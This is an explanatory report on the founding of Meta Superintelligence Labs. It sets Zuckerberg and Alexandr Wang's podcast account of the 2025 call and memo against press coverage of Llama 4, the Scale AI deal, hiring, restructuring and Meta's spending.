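# Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang's account of how Meta Superintelligence Labs was founded

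## What did Zuckerberg and Wang say, and what background does it need?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence division of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta announced it on 30 June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old entrepreneur, in charge. The division trains the AI models behind Meta's products, including Muse, a personal agent app that shops, sends email and books travel for its user. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls the goal "personal superintelligence", by which he means very capable AI that works for each individual user.

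On 12 October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang told the podcast *Cheeky Pint* how Meta Superintelligence Labs was founded. In April 2025, shortly after a lukewarm reception for Meta's Llama 4 models, Zuckerberg messaged Wang asking for a call. After the call, Wang sent him a long memo of advice, and by the summer he was running the new lab. At the end of that year, Zuckerberg was preparing to spend what he loosely called $100 billion or $200 billion on models he had not yet seen. Around the same time, Wang recalled, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took Wang aside and warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Most of these quotations come from *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), a Fortune magazine report on the episode.

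### The people

Zuckerberg founded Meta in 2004 as Facebook. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, describes him as its chairman, chief executive and "largest and controlling shareholder". He holds a majority of the votes.

Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, according to his official Meta biography, *Alexandr Wang*. Scale AI prepares and labels the data that other companies use to train AI models. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and Wang left to become Meta's first chief AI officer.

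Li came to Facebook in 2008 from the bank Morgan Stanley and has been chief financial officer since November 2022, according to Meta's *Susan Li*. She did not take part in the interview. Wang recalled her warning from a private conversation about ten months earlier.

The host, John Collison, is cofounder and president of Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. He had previously interviewed Zuckerberg on stage at Stripe's 2025 conference (Stripe, *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*).

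### The interview as a source

The episode, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), runs for more than two hours and eight minutes, and its twelve timestamped topics follow the order of a product launch. The first 25 minutes cover what people do with Muse, why "the model is the product", and Muse Wonder, the new model that Meta released that day. The next 23 minutes cover how companies build such models. The "Betting $100B" chapter starts at 48:26 and lasts 19 minutes. The three speakers then discuss shopping by AI agents, OpenRouter (a service that passes requests to different AI models) for half a minute, devices beyond the smartphone, funding, and why AI will not be winner-take-all. They don't reach MSL itself until 1:40:46. They spend 27 minutes on it and close with what it is like to work for Zuckerberg.

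The producers nonetheless opened with Zuckerberg's line about the cheque, which appears in the transcript before the three have said "cheers". Witman quotes the same line, and the two versions differ by a word or so, which gives a small check on the press quotations.

Both guests had a stake in how the story came across. Witman notes that each increase in Zuckerberg's spending had worried investors, and he was nine days away from reporting quarterly results to them. A story in which he saw the problem early, took advice and backed the right person serves him well. Wang's stake is more personal, since in the October account he both devised the plan and carried it out. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put his own cash and equity in the Scale AI deal at more than $5 billion. Both men were also speaking on the day they had a model to sell, and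 they were probably more willing to recount a warning of disaster because they believed the disaster had not happened.

None of that makes the account false, and parts of the account are unflattering to the tellers. Zuckerberg conceded, for example, that Meta was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading. But he and Wang were recalling events from eighteen months before, and Wang has told parts of the story elsewhere. Wang gave an interview about the lab in May 2026, and his conversation with the podcaster David Senra appeared in Chinese translation within a week of the *Cheeky Pint* episode, as 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Agreement between these tellings would show that Wang is consistent, but a second witness would be stronger evidence that the account is accurate.

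Collison, the host, also had a business interest, since his company, Stripe, handles payments for Muse. Stripe announced that Meta had connected Muse to Link, Stripe's digital wallet, so that American users can let the agent buy things for them. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the card or account the user has saved there. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card that works only for that purchase. The user approves each total in the chat, and Muse never has access to the payment details.

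Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that volumes were so large that Meta had needed Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He also said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Stripe presumably also gains when Muse buys more. In his first question in the interview, Collison described Muse as possibly the fastest-growing agent or AI app yet, and a later twelve-minute chapter covered commerce by agents.

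Muse is an important customer, but one of many. Link's head, Dan Hill, says the service powers about 200 agents (Konrad, 2026, *Data*). Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, reports that Stripe has taken the lead in agent payments as two assistants, including Muse, have had early success in shopping. Stripe's partnership with Meta predates the app. Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) lists Meta and Google as new partners in its tools for sales through AI agents.

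John Collison also has a family tie to Meta. Meta (2025) announced on 11 April 2025 that his brother Patrick, Stripe's chief executive, would join its board on 15 April, the same month as the phone call to Wang. In its proxy statement, Meta discloses that it pays Stripe for payment processing and that Stripe buys advertising from Meta, both on standard terms. It also discloses investments in partnerships run by NFDG, the venture firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both went to work at MSL. Patrick Collison held an interest in one of the entities. The board considered all this and judged him independent. These ties matter only modestly for reading the interview. They gave John Collison reasons to keep the conversation friendly, but those reasons bear more on what he asked about Muse than on whether the phone call took place.

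### How a model gets made, and why the money goes first

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or following pieces of a vast collection of text, and often images and video. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answers more likely. The resulting model encodes a lot of information about the world but is a poor assistant. In the second stage, post-training, engineers show it examples of good answers, set it tasks and reward success. This stage produces much of what makes a model usable as an agent, such as the ability to operate a browser or finish a job with many steps.

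Wang described the sequence to Senra as something like a production line. A lab has to build the technical systems, prepare the data sets, run pre-training, build more systems for post-training and then run post-training. He said this takes many months for a frontier model, according to 虎嗅网's translation.

A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The standard changes with every release, and no official body decides which models meet it. Muse Wonder is the first MSL model that Meta has called a frontier model.

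A lab does not learn how good its model is until late in the process, but it can make an educated guess. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models and use the results of the small ones to forecast the large one. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) refers to this practice when it presents the new model as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder". The practice helps explain the most quoted line of the interview. In the full version, Zuckerberg said that Meta was "quite excited about the progress" and immediately added, "We haven't seen the models yet." Having partial evidence made his bet less reckless than it would have been with none.

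The long lead time on computing power forced the bet. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. The chips sit in data centres that need land, permits, cooling and above all electricity. Cheeky Pint describes Meta's AI infrastructure as growing past five gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Arranging this much supply usually takes years, and chip makers have waiting lists too. A company that waits until it has a good model before ordering the machines for the next one will get them too late to keep up, but ordering early risks leaving it with a great many machines and only a mediocre model to run on them.

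### Capex, depreciation and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last, such as buildings, servers and network equipment. Meta's capex was $72.2 billion in 2025. On the October earnings call, Li forecast $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to Osmonbekov.

Accountants spread the cost of capex over the years in which the asset is useful, rather than deducting it all from profit when the company pays. The amount deducted each year is called depreciation. Suppose Meta spent $100 billion on equipment and expected it to last five years. (Five years is an assumption to keep the sum simple; buildings last much longer.) Depreciation would then reduce profit by $20 billion a year for five years, which is about a quarter of Meta's 2025 operating income of $83.28 billion. If the models failed, the machines could do other work, but the depreciation would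 continue.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus capex, which is counted in full when it is spent. It shows whether a company can pay for its investments with the cash it brings in. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta spent almost $35 billion on capex and reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, so its operations brought in roughly $33 billion, slightly less than it spent on infrastructure. A company can still report a healthy profit in that position, because only a fraction of the new equipment's cost has been deducted from profit so far. The rest will be deducted as depreciation in later years.

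### Timeline

- **April 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4.
- **April 2025:** Zuckerberg calls Wang, who sends his memo two days later.
- **15 April 2025:** Patrick Collison joins Meta's board.
- **June 2025:** Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hires Wang.
- **30 June 2025:** Zuckerberg announces MSL.
- **July 2025:** Zuckerberg names Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as the lab's chief scientist, reporting to Wang, according to Fortune (2025).
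- **August 2025:** Meta reorganises MSL into four groups; Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, from October 2026, dates the start of the AI overhaul to "fourteen months ago", which points to this month rather than June.
- **October 2025:** Meta cuts about 600 jobs at MSL.
- **20 November 2025:** Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, leaves to start his own company.
- **End of 2025:** Zuckerberg and Wang discuss the cheque, and Li warns Wang at an executive gathering in Hawaii.
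- **8 April 2026:** MSL releases its first model, Muse Spark.
- **13 May 2026:** Wang speaks publicly about the lab for the first time, in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*.
- **27 May 2026:** Meta's shareholders meet, with a proposal against the company's two classes of shares on the agenda.
- **10 August 2026:** MSL releases Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that anyone can download.
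- **8 September 2026:** Meta launches the Muse app in the United States.
- **12 October 2026:** Meta releases Muse Wonder, and *Cheeky Pint* publishes the interview.
- **21 October 2026:** Meta reports negative free cash flow for the third quarter, and Zuckerberg puts the number of people who have set up Muse at more than 10 million.
- **November 2026:** Wang warns in public that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction.

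## How did one phone call lead to a new lab?

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Like earlier Llama models, they were open-weight, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. That policy had won Llama a large following among developers, but *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept overtaking Meta. It reports that 11 of the 14 original Llama authors had left for competitors.

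Many people in the industry called Llama 4 a flop. They complained that Meta had rushed the release and had not been open enough about how it evaluated the models. Meta also seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that gives its models away too. In June, the technology news site The Information reported that Llama was struggling to match OpenAI's models, particularly on complex tasks.

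Critics also made two accusations about test scores. The first concerned Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised second place for Maverick, but it had entered an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that nobody outside the company could download. When the site's operators ranked the version Meta had released, it came about 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. The second accusation was that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. This was more serious but had much less evidence, since it came from an anonymous post. Meta called the claims of gaming "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the uneven performance.

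In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, partly supported the critics when he told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. He also said that Zuckerberg had been upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was hardly neutral, since he disagreed with Meta's direction and was starting a rival company. But his recollection fits Zuckerberg and Wang's account, which he had no reason to support.

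Behemoth was meant to be the largest Llama 4 model, with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta had already used an unfinished version to help train the two smaller models. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not release it that year. In June, Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI* already treated Behemoth as a disappointment and noted that Meta had restructured its AI division after Llama 4. So Zuckerberg tried an ordinary reorganisation before he announced a new lab.

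Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave Big Technology an engineering explanation about a year later. He said Llama 3 had drained Meta's research pipeline, and the company started Llama 4 without the exploratory work that other labs had kept going. Meta was therefore late with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. It was also late with "mixture of experts", a design that splits a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text, so a very large model needs much less computation. Llama 4 was the first Llama to use it. Bosworth said AI had been one of Meta's many bets, but after the disappointment Zuckerberg treated it as the foundation of the whole company.

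Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the shock to before April. They thought the "real wake-up call" was losing the lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, whose models caused a stir when they came out in December 2024 and January 2025, some months before Llama 4. A year later, in the same firm's *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the April release, crediting the "disastrous" Llama 4 with spurring the rebuild. The two explanations could both be true, but the earlier one would mean that Zuckerberg had reason to look for help well before the call to Wang.

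Zuckerberg did not sound as though he was looking for help when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in late April 2025. They spent more than eleven minutes on how Llama 4 compared with other models. Zuckerberg presented Scout and Maverick as a first instalment that was fast, cheap to run and good with images. When Patel raised Maverick's low place on Chatbot Arena, Zuckerberg replied that such rankings were easy to game. He said Meta had found it fairly easy to tune a version that came near the top, but had not tuned the released model that way. In May, news of Behemoth's delay came from the Journal's unnamed sources, not from Meta.

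In October 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had been "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4". This doesn't flatly contradict what he told Patel, since he could have thought Llama 4 was decent but expected its successors to fail. Few chief executives would disown a model three weeks after launching it anyway. Still, if the October account is right, he defended Llama 4 in public in the same month that he privately asked the head of another company what to do about it. That April, unnamed employees told Fortune that Meta's AI research lab was "dying a slow death", according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, stepped down that month after eight years.

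### The call and the memo

As the two men told it on *Cheeky Pint*, Wang was in a staff meeting when his phone showed a WhatsApp notification asking if he had time for a call. "I was like, huh, interesting," he recalled. Zuckerberg remembered the call as lasting about 44 minutes. (That is an oddly exact figure to carry in one's head for eighteen months, so perhaps he had looked at the call log.)

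The memo followed two days later. Zuckerberg summarised it as "here's what I think I would do if I were in your position", and Witman picks out two principles from what he remembered of it.

The memo began with talent density, the idea that a few outstanding researchers, each with a lot of computing power, do better than a large staff. A practical argument for this is that researchers at an AI lab share a limited supply of chips, so each additional person leaves less for everyone else's experiments. One bad decision about a large training run can also waste months. Meta had thousands of people working on AI, so the advice was harder to follow than it sounds.

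The other principle was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was prepared to rebuild the team, and the producers of *Cheeky Pint* call the result "a complete talent reboot". To replace a large team with a small and exceptional one, Zuckerberg needed somebody who could identify the best researchers at other labs and persuade them to leave. He said he had been quietly impressed by Wang for years.

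No copy of the memo appears to be public. Its contents come from Zuckerberg, who described it after he had acted on it. People tend to remember the advice they took, so if Wang made other recommendations that Meta ignored, as he may have, Zuckerberg would be most likely to forget those.

Wang had given his version to David Senra in an interview published the day before. *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, a summary and partial transcript by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, includes the same message asking for a call. But in this version several calls followed, and Zuckerberg kept asking what Wang thought Meta should do. Wang did not know where the conversations were leading, and he realized how serious they were only when the two men discussed the terms of a deal.

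The accounts also differ on what the advice was. Zuckerberg recalled that "the very first thing" in the memo was that Meta didn't need many people. In 龙's summary, Wang first told Zuckerberg that Meta was an unusual company because its products are about what people want to do. The 虎嗅网 translation of the same interview includes more of Wang's argument. He said very capable AI would take over most of the things people have to do, leaving them more time for their friends and interests, which is what they use Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for. Meta could therefore gain a great deal from such AI, and its apps already reached 3.5 billion people a day.

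Wang may have made this point on a call and put the staffing advice at the top of the memo. Each man may also have remembered the part that mattered most to him. For Zuckerberg, who had a failing team, that would be how to organise a lab. Wang was explaining to Senra why Meta had built a personal agent when much of the industry was building tools for programmers, and he remembered an argument for building one.

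Wang has been consistent about the cause. According to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, he told the Core Memory podcast in May 2026 that Llama 4's trajectory directly triggered his move. He told Senra that Llama 4 had not been on the track Meta wanted, and a day later Zuckerberg also used the word "trajectory". After working together for a year and a half, the two have probably settled on a shared way of telling the story. SuanNi also lists three guiding principles for the lab, while Zuckerberg recalled two from the memo, but the lab could easily have added one that was not in the original advice.

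### The Scale AI deal

Wang resisted Zuckerberg's first proposal that he join Meta, according to Goldman and Garfinkle's source, whom they describe as familiar with the negotiations. He would leave Scale AI only if the deal gave its investors an immediate and worthwhile return. The two men bargained on and off throughout May, starting with a $5 billion investment by Meta and ending at $14.3 billion. The press has also reported $20 billion as the top of the range, though Goldman and Garfinkle don't give that figure.

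The companies announced the deal on 12 June 2025. O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Meta called it a "strategic partnership and investment". Meta got 49% of Scale AI at a price that valued the whole company at a little over $29 billion. Shortly before, Scale had announced a tender offer, in which existing shareholders can sell some of their shares, at a valuation of $25 billion. So Meta paid about a sixth more than the tender offer price, and it also got Wang and a small group of his staff.

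Most of the cash went to Scale's shareholders, which met Wang's condition. Lucy Guo, who co-founded the company with him and left in 2018, received $750 million.

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, at least for now. Wang stayed on as Scale's chairman while working full-time for Meta and, according to Newcomer's headline, kept control of Scale. Scale appointed Jason Droege as its new chief executive and said it would remain independent and favour no particular AI model. Meta also agreed to buy at least $500 million of data from Scale each year for five years, according to Goldman and Garfinkle's source.

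The same source described a clause designed to keep Wang at Meta. If he leaves, Meta's shares convert at a rate of 1.5. If this means that each becomes one and a half ordinary shares, Meta's 49 shares in every 100 would become 73.5 in every 124.5, or 59% of the company. An early departure would therefore shrink Wang's stake by about a fifth, along with those of all the other shareholders, including the investors and former colleagues he had been bargaining for.

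If Meta mainly wanted Wang, buying half of Scale, a data-labelling company, was a roundabout way to hire him. Nusca (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", the industry's word for buying a company to hire its people. Kan and colleagues put "investment" in quotation marks and say that Meta wanted Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, which tests AI models.

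Antitrust law probably explains the form of the deal. Fortune (2025) pointed out during the talks that a deal short of an acquisition is harder for regulators to block. American companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares, but not of non-voting shares. Wingfield and O'Regan, in *Meta’s Risky Scale AI Bet Shows Self-Assurance—or Hubris*, compare the deal with Google's agreement with Character.AI and a similar one by Microsoft. In 2024 Google paid Character.AI for a licence to its technology and hired its founders, and the company continued without them.

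Meta had its own reason to be careful. From mid-April to late May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission was in court trying to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Nothing on the record shows that the trial influenced the Scale deal, but an outright takeover would have been awkward to announce two weeks after the trial ended.

Scale remained formally independent, but that did not reassure its other customers. Wang had built the business on neutrality, and in 2024 he told Fortune that nearly every major language model used its data. An AI lab that orders training data shows its supplier what it is trying to teach its models, and Meta now owned about half of the supplier. Within days, news reports said that Google and OpenAI planned to stop working with Scale. Reuters reported that Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million there that year.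 Meta's promised $500 million a year would more than replace Google's spending, but perhaps not that of several large customers at once. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and Droege said that it had expanded too quickly.

Competitors benefited from the confusion. Garrett Lord is chief executive of Handshake, a recruitment company that had just started supplying experts to train AI models. He told Newcomer that the volume of enquiries was "on a whole new level". Some observers suspected that Meta had wanted to deprive its rivals of data. Ryan Kolln, who runs another competitor, Appen, doubted this. He told Fortune that labs benefit from having several suppliers with different specialities, so a company that tried to corner the supply would itself be taking a risk.

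Scale's employees had little warning. When Wang walked down the stairs at the San Francisco office the day after the announcement, they didn't know whether he was still their boss, and many thought he had already left, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). They applauded him, and he teared up.

### Do the dates fit together?

Zuckerberg and Wang say the call took place in April 2025, shortly after Llama 4 was released. Wang told Senra that the deal took five or six weeks, which 虎嗅网 counts from the first call. The deal was announced on 12 June, so that count would put the call in the first week of May. A call in the days after Llama 4's release would have come nearly ten weeks before the announcement.

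The dates could fit if the call came at the very end of April, about six weeks before the deal. "Shortly after" would then mean more than three weeks, which is possible when people are recalling events from eighteen months earlier. But the bargaining was under way in May, so the call, the memo, the further calls and Wang's initial refusal would all have to fit into a few days. Goldman and Garfinkle also mention invitations to Zuckerberg's houses at Lake Tahoe and in Palo Alto, and those visits would have taken time too.

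It seems more likely that the call came earlier in April and that Wang's five or six weeks cover the bargaining. The period from 1 May to 12 June is exactly six weeks. In 龙's summary, the two men completed the whole transaction in that time, but 龙 gives no starting point, which would fit this reading. If so, 虎嗅网 or Wang himself conflated the first call with the start of the negotiations.

The April date has decent support. Goldman and Garfinkle reported in June 2025, sixteen months before the *Cheeky Pint* episode, that Zuckerberg had reached out to Wang in April to say he wanted to work more closely with him. Their source may have been close to Wang or to Meta, so the report is not wholly independent, but nobody was yet using the story to promote a new model. The Information wrote that same month that Zuckerberg had "increasingly" sought Wang's advice over "recent months". That sounds more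 like a habit that grew over the spring, much as Wang described it to Senra, than one decisive conversation.

The Financial Times reportedly dates the start of deal talks to early 2025, which is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg and Wang's account. If those talks were about Wang joining Meta, either the newspaper has the order of events wrong or they do. But the companies may have been discussing something more ordinary, such as a further investment. Facebook had bought data from Scale since 2019, and Meta had joined Scale's $1 billion funding round in 2024. The $5 billion opening figure, for non-voting shares, would fit such talks. If this guess is right, the April call turned an existing negotiation into an effort to recruit Wang.

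The two men also knew each other already. In his memo of 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that he and Wang had worked together for several years, as reported by Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Wang told Senra that they had spoken about once every six months. Zuckerberg might well have described that as working together, since Wang was a supplier and the memo was introducing him to the staff. They also had a mutual friend in Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, who was a longtime investor in Scale and had advised Meta for the past year.

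Zuckerberg was also talking to people other than Wang. That spring Meta held talks about buying Perplexity, an AI search company, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. AIwire (2025) adds Runway, which makes video models, and the voice company PlayAI. The Scale discussions appear to have run alongside many of these. If Sutskever had sold, Meta's new lab might have grown out of that deal instead.

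The call probably took place, and probably in April. It is a fair starting point for Wang's involvement, though Meta had already been dealing with Scale for six years and Zuckerberg was looking well beyond one adviser for a remedy.

### The announcement of 30 June 2025

Eighteen days after the Scale deal, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff about the new organisation in a memo. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and described the company's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but people generally use it for AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field.

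Meta Superintelligence Labs took in all the existing AI groups: the teams that built the Llama models, the product teams, and FAIR, the research lab LeCun had founded. Zuckerberg added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer of the whole division. Friedman joined to lead it with him and took charge of AI products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

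Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation". He held this opinion before Muse succeeded, and his praise in October 2026 was nearly the same. He also argued that Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence. He said its business could pay for much more computing power than smaller labs could afford, and its company structure (in practice, his voting majority) let it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness".

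Wang told Senra that he, Friedman and others helped write a memo called "Personal Superintelligence" in June 2025. Zuckerberg published an essay with that title on 30 July. Wang may have meant the staff memo, where the phrase also appears, or he may have misdated the essay by a month. A one-month error would be enough to explain the problem with the date of the phone call.

The appointment surprised many people in the field, because Wang was not a computer scientist and had always stressed that Scale did not build models. Shortly before the announcement, Goldman and Garfinkle asked a Meta AI researcher whether the company's scientists would accept him as their leader, and the researcher said "Nope." A former manager at Scale thought this underrated Wang, describing him as an incredible salesman but also "a very technically capable guy".

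## Did Meta build the lab as Wang had advised?

Zuckerberg remembered Wang's memo advising Meta to rely on a few outstanding researchers and be willing to start from scratch. Meta followed both pieces of advice fairly closely in TBD Lab, the small group inside Meta Superintelligence Labs that trains its main models. The rest of the division began with Meta's existing staff and shrank only later. Then, in 2026, Meta put about 6,500 people, many against their will, into a separate unit that produces training material for the models. This seems to conflict with the advice that Meta didn't need many people.

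### Hiring

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself in the spring and summer of 2025, writing to researchers directly. The Wall Street Journal reported that one researcher thought the message was a hoax and did not answer for several days. Others hesitated because they doubted that Meta was any good at AI or were unsure how its reorganisations would affect their jobs. Some also saw a conflict of strategy between the new lab and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

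Seven of the 11 researchers Zuckerberg announced came from OpenAI. The 11 included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Jack Rae, who had led pre-training for Google's Gemini. Meta's own technology chief has said the company was late with reasoning models, so Meta seems to have chosen the researchers to fill known gaps as well as for their fame.

Zuckerberg also tried to buy whole teams. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence. Talks with Perplexity and with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, broke down over price and strategy. Meta did hire Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, who joined in July to work alongside Nat Friedman. The failed deals may have kept Meta closer to Wang's advice, because it could choose researchers one at a time instead of taking on all of a company's employees.

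The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg offered employees of OpenAI and Google packages worth between $1 million and $100 million. The best-documented offer, to 24-year-old Matt Deitke, was higher. Deitke had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington and helped build Molmo, a model that works with images as well as text, at the Allen Institute for AI. He then co-founded Vercept, a start-up with about ten employees. He turned down $125 million from Meta, but accepted after Zuckerberg met him in person and doubled the offer to a reported $250 million over four years. The new offer was about fifteen times what Vercept had raised from investors.

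Such sums look less strange next to what Meta spends on machines. Deitke's package comes to $62.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of Meta's capex in 2025. If Meta had paid 50 researchers at that rate, which it almost certainly did not, the total would have been about $3.1 billion a year, or 4% of that capex. A researcher who prevents one failed training run could plausibly be worth the money. But nobody can know in advance which researcher will do that, and Deitke, at 24, had only a short record to judge by.

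Ethan Knight resigned from the core team after less than a month and went back to OpenAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*. Two other AI researchers, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, also left Meta, though a spokesperson said neither had started work in TBD Lab. Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind in April, wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". This was only one confirmed loss from a team of about 50, but it showed that money alone would not keep everyone there. By then Meta had also frozen hiring across its AI division, which the Wall Street Journal reported in August.

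### A small lab inside a large division

In August 2025 Meta divided MSL into four groups. Wang ran TBD Lab himself. Friedman led Products and Applied Research, which put the models into products. FAIR continued longer-term research, and MSL Infra ran the computing systems they all needed.

A journalist who visited Meta's headquarters that September found TBD Lab next to Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required a special badge. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes Wang, Friedman, Gross and "a couple of dozen researchers" moving between the desks. Zuckerberg told the same journalist on the ACCESS podcast that he wanted the smallest group that could "fit the whole thing in their heads at once". He also wanted few layers of management, because he thought managers quickly lost their technical skills.

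Zuckerberg said he set the researchers no deadlines, since they were competitive enough to put pressure on themselves and a date would only make them settle for less. On another podcast that week he compared the lab to a boat in which one person who isn't pulling their weight does great damage, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. (A researcher who sits a few steps from the chief executive may feel some pressure all the same.)

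This description is close to the memo as Zuckerberg later recalled it, and he gave it a year before Meta had a successful product to explain. The September interviews are therefore better evidence than the October 2026 podcast that he had adopted the idea. He even used the same word for the problem, saying that Meta had not been on the "trajectory" it needed and that he had decided to "take a step back and build a new lab".

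Zuckerberg's claim to Sources that Meta had far more computing power per researcher than any other lab is harder to assess. He gave no figures, and the answer depends heavily on whom he counted as a researcher. The same chips provide about 60 times as much computing power per person when divided among the 50 people in TBD Lab as when divided among the roughly 3,000 in MSL, so the claim could well be true of TBD Lab but not of MSL as a whole.

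### The October cuts and LeCun's departure

When Meta announced MSL, it placed the new lab alongside nearly all its existing AI staff rather than starting from scratch. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in the division, from FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, but spared TBD Lab. In a memo that Axios reported, Wang told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would become more "load-bearing". CNBC put the division at just under 3,000 people after the cuts, so Meta had removed about one job in six.

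According to People Matters, a human resources publication, the division kept recruiting AI researchers and engineers while it cut those posts. One would expect a company trying to raise the average quality of a team to replace some people with others. But MSL still had about 3,000 people after the cuts, so "a complete talent reboot", the phrase used by the producers of *Cheeky Pint*, describes TBD Lab much better than MSL.

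LeCun left on 20 November. He had founded FAIR in 2013, and his reputation had long helped Meta recruit scientists. He argued that Meta and the other leading companies would reach a dead end because they focused too narrowly on large language models, the kind of system behind Llama and Muse. He wanted to work on "world models", which are meant to represent the physical world, remember and plan. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. It does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

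LeCun's criticism is about what Meta was building, so hiring a better team would not address it. If he is right that language models are a dead end, the best language-model researchers would only reach it sooner. The models released since he left have not settled the question, because his claim was about the long run.

LeCun also criticized Wang himself, telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang learned fast but had no experience of research or of what attracts researchers to a place and drives them away. Wang had indeed never run a research lab, but he doesn't describe research as an outsider might. In 虎嗅网's summary of his interview with David Senra, he likens it to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than everything else, and contrasts it with building a skyscraper, where steady work brings steady progress. He said he had given up the hands-on style he used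 at Scale AI and become more of a coach. LeCun would presumably agree with most of that, but describing research well doesn't show that Wang can lead it.

### How many people?

Published figures for the size of Meta's AI effort run from about 50 to about 7,000. They mostly count different things.

| Figure | Date | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | September 2025 | TBD Lab only |
| Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | All four groups of MSL, after the job cuts |
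| Fewer than 200 | February to September 2026 | Everyone who worked on the Muse app, on both the model and the product |
| About 6,500 | June 2026 | Applied AI, a separate engineering unit |
| About 7,000 | Spring 2026 | Employees whom Meta moved to new AI work |
| 75,472 | End of June 2026 | All of Meta, including about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs |

Wang gave Senra the Muse figure. He said that the whole leadership knew the app might be one of Meta's most important products of the year, but did not send in other departments. He argued that large organisations tend to make patchwork products because every product manager wants to add something, and that users can tell. The team had a prototype in one to two weeks.

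His count of "fewer than 200" is fair for the people who made the app, but it probably leaves out many others whose work Meta needed to make it. Other groups install and maintain the chips Muse runs on. If Applied AI's training material went into Muse's models, as the unit's purpose suggests, thousands more people contributed something.

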